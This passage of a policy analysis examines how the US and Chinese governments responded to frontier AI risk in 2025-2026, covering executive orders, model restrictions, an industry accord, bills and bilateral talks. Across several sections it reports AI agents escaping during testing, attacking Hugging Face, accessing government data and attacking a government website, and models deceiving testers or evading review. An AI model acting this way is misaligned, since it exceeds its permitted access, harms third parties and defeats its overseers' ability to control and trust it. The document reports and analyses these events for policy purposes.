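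The order did not require companies to delay their work, so a company could report that its model had deceived testers and continue training it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

In March 2024, a report that the State Department had commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI described loss of control over AI and its use as a weapon as the two main dangers. The report recommended that Congress outlaw training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. The government did not adopt this recommendation.

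The *National Security Memorandum on AI* of October 2024 contained arguments for both caution and speed. It directed the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models with their developers' consent. The tests would cover hacking and weapons, and whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The memorandum also warned that the United States could lose ground to competitors if it adopted AI too slowly.

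Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, similarly told Axios just before he left office that he wanted the country both to beat China and to avoid unleashing capabilities that nobody had prepared for. That comes close to using the danger as a reason to lead. But Sullivan had wanted a large lead over China in computing for military reasons since at least 2022, so fear of uncontrolled AI was at most an additional motive.

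### Vance on safety and a pause

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the new vice president, JD Vance, said he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. He added that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. In May, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

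Vance gave almost the same answer that Chalmers heard at West Point some fifteen years earlier. He did not deny that AI might get out of control, but he feared Chinese power more. His answer explains why a worried government might not stop, but does not show that the worry made it go faster. It also leaves room for a deal, because a leader who objects to pausing alone might accept a pause that China visibly joined.

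The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July under a full title that begins *Winning the Race*, acknowledged that developers poorly understand how frontier systems work inside. It told DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a program on AI control and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The plan's stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

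The plan therefore treats control as a problem that delays adoption, and funds research to speed it up. Wei Dai's argument about legible safety problems predicts this effect.

### What defense officials said and did

Defense officials who speak on the record about keeping control of AI usually mean control of weapons. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI should support decisions about nuclear weapons but never make them. A framework issued with Biden's memorandum required a human to stay involved in those decisions. This requirement limits how the government uses AI but doesn't affect how quickly companies improve it.

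In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Few official documents compare the two risks so openly. Because Hegseth accepted some risk of misalignment for the sake of speed, the memo is good evidence that an official can know about the danger without slowing down, but it is not evidence that the danger made him hurry.

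The Pentagon then clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not consider the models reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal judge blocked parts of that decision in March, and the government appealed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The dispute was about who sets the limits on military AI, but it also showed other companies that they could lose government business by setting safety limits.

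### The order of June 2, 2026

The Trump administration changed course because of concern about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company kept it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

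In late May, the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an AI executive order, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before outside partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

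*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) creates a voluntary review of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government early access and help it choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next. The order rules out any mandatory license. It refers to "global AI dominance" and to adversaries, but does not mention China or loss of control.

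Such a review could still catch some misaligned models, because a system needs hacking skills to break out of its developer's computers. But it would miss a deceptive model that was only average at hacking. It also comes late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any customer had used them.

A review before release also leaves the company free to use its new model for research. At the rate of progress METR has measured, AI's time horizon grows about 21% in 30 days. Customers would wait that long for the new model, while the developer could already be using it to build the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is shorter, but it restricts the use that drives recursive self-improvement.

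### Two models held back in June

On June 12, 2026, administration officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. About four hours after the call, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

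The letter did not explain the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department's own tests of Fable had raised no significant concerns.

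Politics may have played a part, since Hegseth celebrated the order and the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. But a grudge against Anthropic would not explain why the White House soon treated OpenAI similarly, though more gently. It asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

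Both restrictions ended as one would expect if the worry was misuse. The restriction on Fable ended on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after more government tests and about two weeks later than planned. Nobody asked either company to show that its model would stay under control. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked on Fable's "alignment", by which he meant alignment with American interests.

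The administration also accepted some drawbacks. The NSA had been using Mythos and lost access to it, as did companies that relied on the model to find flaws in their own systems. Sacks had defended the June 12 order as a last resort, but by the end of the month he was warning against restricting access to the best American models. He wrote that Trump's strategy was to win a global race by favoring innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

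Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official insisted companies decide when to release models and need no permission. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes Trump on most issues, but the timing supports its argument, since the government had taken a model off the market ten days after ruling out mandatory licenses. It can delay a release, and it could do so if a model's own behavior alarmed officials enough.

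### A secret framework and a weaker testing center

The attack on Hugging Face gave officials a reason to worry about the models themselves. On August 4 the White House met leading technology companies. Tucker (2026), reporting on secret safety measures that the White House was working on with firms, wrote that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The framework for reviewing models was ready by then, but the June order had set its August 1 deadline before the attack.

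The White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It planned to exempt lower-cost open models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). On September 9, a coalition that ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI (2026)). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*). It might include tests for loss of control, but no delay has been traced to such a test.

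The government's main AI testers have lost some of their independence. The AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the government were increasingly afraid of losing control of AI, it would probably strengthen the center, which is the only civilian body that can test for that risk.

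### "Whoever wins AI, wins!"

Trump rejected Amodei's call for pacing within two days. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He also told an audience by phone that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*).

These statements favor racing, but they are poor evidence that fear of misaligned AI causes it. Trump said that AI was a prize, and did not argue that America had to build it first because it was dangerous. A president who was not worried about misaligned AI could have written the same post.

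His government nevertheless responded to the models' misconduct two weeks later. Nextgov/FCW had reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census Bureau and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

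1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

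The first layer addresses misaligned AI directly, which the June order did not, and it covers training as well as release. The fourth layer could give a worried employee or auditor a way to reach people who can overrule the chief executive. If companies carry out all four, they should catch more problems like the weak monitoring that OpenAI's staff complained about before the attack.

The accord does not say how dangerous a model must be before a company stops, and it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance used the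 occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

On the four-step scale, the accord is a written pledge. It is weaker than the companies' original safety frameworks, which at least promised to pause. OpenAI let in outside evaluators in November, but it had promised to do so before the accord. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before the signing, but nothing connects the cancellation to the accord.

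On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term makes the debate harder to follow because it covers ordinary chatbots, which are not what researchers mean when they call for a ban on superintelligence.

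### What chip export controls reveal

The United States government has done far more to slow China's AI companies than its own. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly out of fear that they could strengthen a rival's armed forces. A few weeks before the first rules, Sullivan said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies of this kind.

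Someone who feared misaligned AI might also want these chip controls, because an escaped Chinese system would threaten Americans too. But they would want some limit on American systems as well, unless they thought American developers were much safer. The controls contain no such limit, and officials have not defended them by arguing that American developers are much safer.

Even fear of China has shaped policy inconsistently. In 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a Biden rule controlling the worldwide spread of AI chips, days before companies had to comply. In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, who had advised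 Trump on AI, called it "baffling" that the same government would loosen chip controls for China and then cut off even close allies from Anthropic's models.

The United States has since tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, which the older rules did not prevent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a license since November 19, 2026, for advanced chips that go to data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. If that forecast is right, one American rule could delay a Chinese company by about six months, several times as long as Anthropic postponed its training run.

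The controls could still help American companies slow down. By the earlier formula, a leader's pause delays the frontier by no more than its lead. If American companies were four months ahead of China and the controls extended that lead to ten, a joint American pause could delay the frontier by up to ten months. Amodei supports both chip controls and pacing, which complement each other in this way. A longer lead makes a pause less risky, but someone still has to decide to pause, and Trump has shown no interest in doing so.

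### Congress

Many members of Congress share the administration's main worry. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reported that Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks warned in June 2026 that China was eroding America's lead. Others have proposed laws that explicitly mention loss of control. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit advanced systems to federal tests that cover this risk. No bill that would restrain frontier development, including this one, had become law by early December 2026.

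The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the list of traits would criminalize some of today's AI. Like every early warning threshold, the ban may come too late if it applies only to superintelligence, but it would cover products that people already use if it applies earlier.

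In November Casar made a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. It would leave existing products on sale and target the process that Amodei also wants to slow down. Inspectors would struggle to enforce it, however, because AI already writes much of the companies' code, and lawmakers would have to define how much help from AI is too much.

Anthropic has been circulating its own confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to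 rewrite it.

Proof of an imminent catastrophe is an especially hard standard to meet for misaligned AI. When officials suspect misuse, they can show a judge that a model explains how to make a weapon. But a deceptive model may behave well in every test, and Anthropic has complained that its own tests are ambiguous. Under the draft, this uncertainty would favor release. The bill does protect companies from arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic received in June, which is a legitimate aim. But in his November essay, Amodei asked for a broader power to block models, and a company that wants this power to exist has reason to ask for a lower standard.

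The override matters because states have acted while Congress has not. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. It does not require any developer to delay its work. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what he considers a costly patchwork of state AI laws, so the federal government has worked to remove even these modest duties.

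The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for a federal AI law. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The publication Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races, but that candidates backed by pro-safety groups did well and strong legislation had become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which could make companies' internal warnings public even if no bill passes. But voters complained mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the new majority could pass a popular AI law that does nothing about loss of control.

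Any bill also needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. One way to get his signature is to write the accord's four layers into law. The accord allows for Congress eventually doing this, and Trump would find it hard to call his own agreement a burden on innovation. Another way is to attach AI provisions to a bill he needs. In early December members were trying to do this with the annual defense bill, but the provisions they were discussing were stricter chip controls on China.

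## Chinese policy

Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under human control far more readily than Trump does. President Xi Jinping has spoken of this in almost the same words since 2023, and a Chinese standards committee has described AI systems trying to take control from people. Regulators have also kept AI products from the public, but no public record shows that they did so for fear of losing control of a model.

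### Official warnings about loss of control

In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles under which AI should always remain under human control. In February 2025 the government added AI to its national emergency plan, which also covers epidemics and cyberattacks. In April Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI brought risks unlike any before, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

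The most explicit text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published in September 2024. Its list of possible future dangers includes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. In the September 2025 revision, the committee made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It recommended that people keep the final say over important decisions and that operators be able to shut systems down in an emergency. The revision came ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the committee's concern about losing control predates the alarm of 2026.

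Two Chinese words make these texts easy to misread. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a document about AI *anquan* may concern misaligned systems, hackers or forbidden political content. *Kekong*, "controllable", can mean that people are able to stop a system or that China does not depend on foreigners for it. Xi used the word in both senses at the Politburo session, when he called for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable, and for chips and software that were independent and controllable.

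| Date | Text | Loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2023** | Rules on generative AI services | Not named | Binding on services for the public |
| **October 2023** | Global AI Governance Initiative | Named | None |
| **September 2024** | AI Safety Governance Framework | Named as a future risk | None |
| **February 2025** | National emergency plan | AI risks in general | Directs officials to prepare |
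| **September 2025** | Revised framework | A guiding principle | None |
| **January 2026** | Amended Cybersecurity Law | AI risks in general | Binding, but sets no test or threshold |

### What regulators can block

China's August 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register the service if it could influence public opinion. Local authorities announce new registrations a few at a time, as Shanghai and Beijing did in summer 2026 according to headlines in Yicai's *在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

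A technical document from 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessment looks for, most of them about content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company samples its model's answers to a bank of test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The document advises companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it sets no test for these abilities, so a deceptive model could pass if its answers were politically acceptable.

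The approval process has delayed at least one prominent product. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, once regulators had approved it. The delay of about 24 weeks was four times as long as the one Anthropic planned in 2026, though Baidu could keep training the chatbot and let invited users try it. In a spring 2025 campaign, the internet regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including unregistered services and apps that digitally undressed people in photos.

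The Chinese state is therefore able and willing to stop an AI product. But its rules are poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese model could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, before its developer had to register anything.

China's rules on reporting incidents come closer to covering misaligned AI. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. This duty would probably apply to a model that escaped and attacked other computers, but only after the escape.

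### The September 2026 summit

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Governments can therefore want AI safety talks for reasons other than fear of AI.

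On September 14, two days after Amodei called for pacing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Forlini reports that many in China saw the proposed slowdown as another attempt to protect the American lead, like the chip controls. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" and noted that it came just as the gap between American and Chinese models was shrinking. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said China "does not need U.S. permission" to speed up or slow down.

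Amodei's proposal gave China grounds for suspicion. He wanted both countries to accept a speed limit while the United States continued to withhold advanced chips, and an equal limit would keep the leading country ahead. Even a Chinese government terrified of misaligned AI might have refused those terms and hoped for better ones. China's rejection of the American debate is therefore weak evidence that it did not fear misaligned AI.

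Later that month Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks, according to the commerce ministry's statement in Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other of threats.

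Xi visited the White House on September 24. In public, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's official summary of the private talks. According to that summary, Xi repeated the point about human control, proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and said they should learn from each other rather than guard against each other. The quoted passages do not mention slowing AI development.

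Hours before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". He seems to have been right about China's position on limiting AI development.

After the visit, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They announced no limits on training, capabilities or releases. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought regular contact between officials could make relations more durable.

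A channel for reporting incidents could still be valuable. The players in RAND's exercise would have needed one to work with China to contain the rogue AI. It might also build the trust that a later agreement to slow down would require. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI had not disclosed that agents used a German wiki to swap tips.

In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, described what the November round of US-China AI talks might settle. According to its post, republished as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the negotiators had put off the specifics for lack of time. The two sides first needed to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behavior amounts to serious loss of control. They also had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a side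 that failed to report. The agenda reflects serious concern about loss of control, but it covers how to recognize and report such an event, not the pace of development.

### What happened in November

On November 10 Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had still not happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

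Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. It is unclear whether their governments also held the AI dialogue. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri welcomed the agreement to hold the dialogue but reported no results, and a caption still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Neither government is known to have published an account of a separate session by early December.

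The leaders' own meeting produced three statements about AI:

- Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
- Trump told NBC that both sides favored "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology.
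- Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Xinhua's summary does not mention this.

The military agreement is the most concrete of the three. It builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements concern how armed forces use AI, and neither limits how quickly companies can build more capable models.

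The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and the leaders left that dispute unresolved. Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This argument for racing is based on fear of misuse. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

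### What Chinese companies promise and do

Chinese developers have made written pledges too. Zhipu, a Beijing company, was among the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to organize safety teams and test their models, but did not specify a danger level at which they would stop.

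In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework that sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models normally, must add safeguards to yellow-zone models, and should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. The laboratory tested recent models for dangers such as strategic deception and self-copying and found none in the red zone, so the framework led to no suspensions. The laboratory also could not have forced a commercial developer to suspend a model.

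Some company leaders openly want superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that can improve itself. Leading Chinese scientists have been more cautious. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, signed a statement in Beijing in 2024 saying that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Alibaba could pursue Wu's goal and still comply with the statement if people approved each step, but neither Chinese law nor Alibaba's published promises clearly require that approval.

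Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and they cannot take them back once they do. Altman said he delayed OpenAI's downloadable model in 2025 for this reason. A company afraid of losing control of its model would hesitate to publish it this way. But Chinese developers may reasonably think that a model some months behind the frontier is too weak to be dangerous.

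The pace of releases also shows little sign of caution. Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 and a version with stronger reasoning four months later. It reportedly expects much longer gaps between releases only if it can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad.

The wait would then end when Moonshot found more computing power, whether or not its models had become easier to control, though someone who saw only the release dates might think the company was unusually careful. DeepSeek reportedly had a similar delay in 2025 because of trouble training on Huawei chips. Such delays set a company back in a race, since at METR's rate the time horizon of the best models more than triples in six months.

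### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Government plans mostly support the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for superintelligence.

China's chip purchases also suggest that it is planning for a long competition. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China could buy under license, as the Chinese tried to develop their own chips. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. A government that expected a race for world dominance to end within a year or two would probably buy every good chip it could get rather than wait to develop its own.

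Something other than fear may keep a country from racing toward superintelligence. Officials who expect AI to matter mostly in factories and hospitals have no reason to race, however safe they think superintelligence is. A shortage of chips would also hold a country back.

The opposing view is that China's caution is mostly diplomacy. Xi gives up nothing by calling for human control, and the call makes China look responsible next to a president who rejects guardrails. China is also behind in AI, so it would benefit if talk of danger slowed the country in the lead. It has kept its official goal, set in 2017, of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

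If China's main aim was to slow the Americans down, it had a good opportunity in September, when the heads of the leading American companies asked to slow down. Its foreign ministry instead called the debate fear-mongering, which is hard to reconcile with that aim. The standards committee published its warnings in English as well, but they are hard to explain as diplomacy alone because they include detailed technical advice for Chinese developers. Forlini quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the advisory firm DGA, who believes Xi wants a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". Triolo added that the two governments had not yet agreed on basics such as which models to test and how.

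Most likely, Chinese officials consider loss of control a real problem for the future but have not yet given up anything to prevent it. The Chinese government has reached the written-pledges step of the four-step scale.

Evidence of the racing effect is even harder to find. Xi presents faster AI development as a way to achieve growth and independence from foreign technology. He does not argue in public that China must build superintelligence first because others would lose control of it. China may well be hurrying in some areas, but its stated reasons have little to do with misaligned AI.

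While China is behind, its restraint would matter mainly because a pause that Americans could verify would answer Vance's objection to an American one.

### How secrecy limits the evidence

Much of the best evidence about American companies comes from lawsuits, leaked documents, resignations and reporters who saw internal emails, but comparable material from China is rare. Even basic facts about the talks with Washington are hard to get. On October 8, a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the AI dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

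A state can hide that it is racing, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program. A secret Chinese project to build superintelligence would need large amounts of computing power and electricity. Foreign intelligence agencies might notice this, but they could mistake the project for ordinary commercial AI.

Secrecy can also hide restraint. If a Chinese model tried to escape during a test, officials might order its developer not to release it, and neither would have much reason to announce this. The lack of any known case is therefore weaker evidence that there has been no restraint in China than it would be for the United States, where employees and journalists have exposed several incidents that companies did not disclose. Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 and publish their accounts, which would show a sharp fall in spending on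 computing but might not show the reason for it.

Outsiders could judge a published rule more easily. In his Caixin article, Abiri points out that incident reporting works only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. If China required its companies to test models for deception and self-copying before release, foreigners could read the standard and see whether any models were delayed by it.
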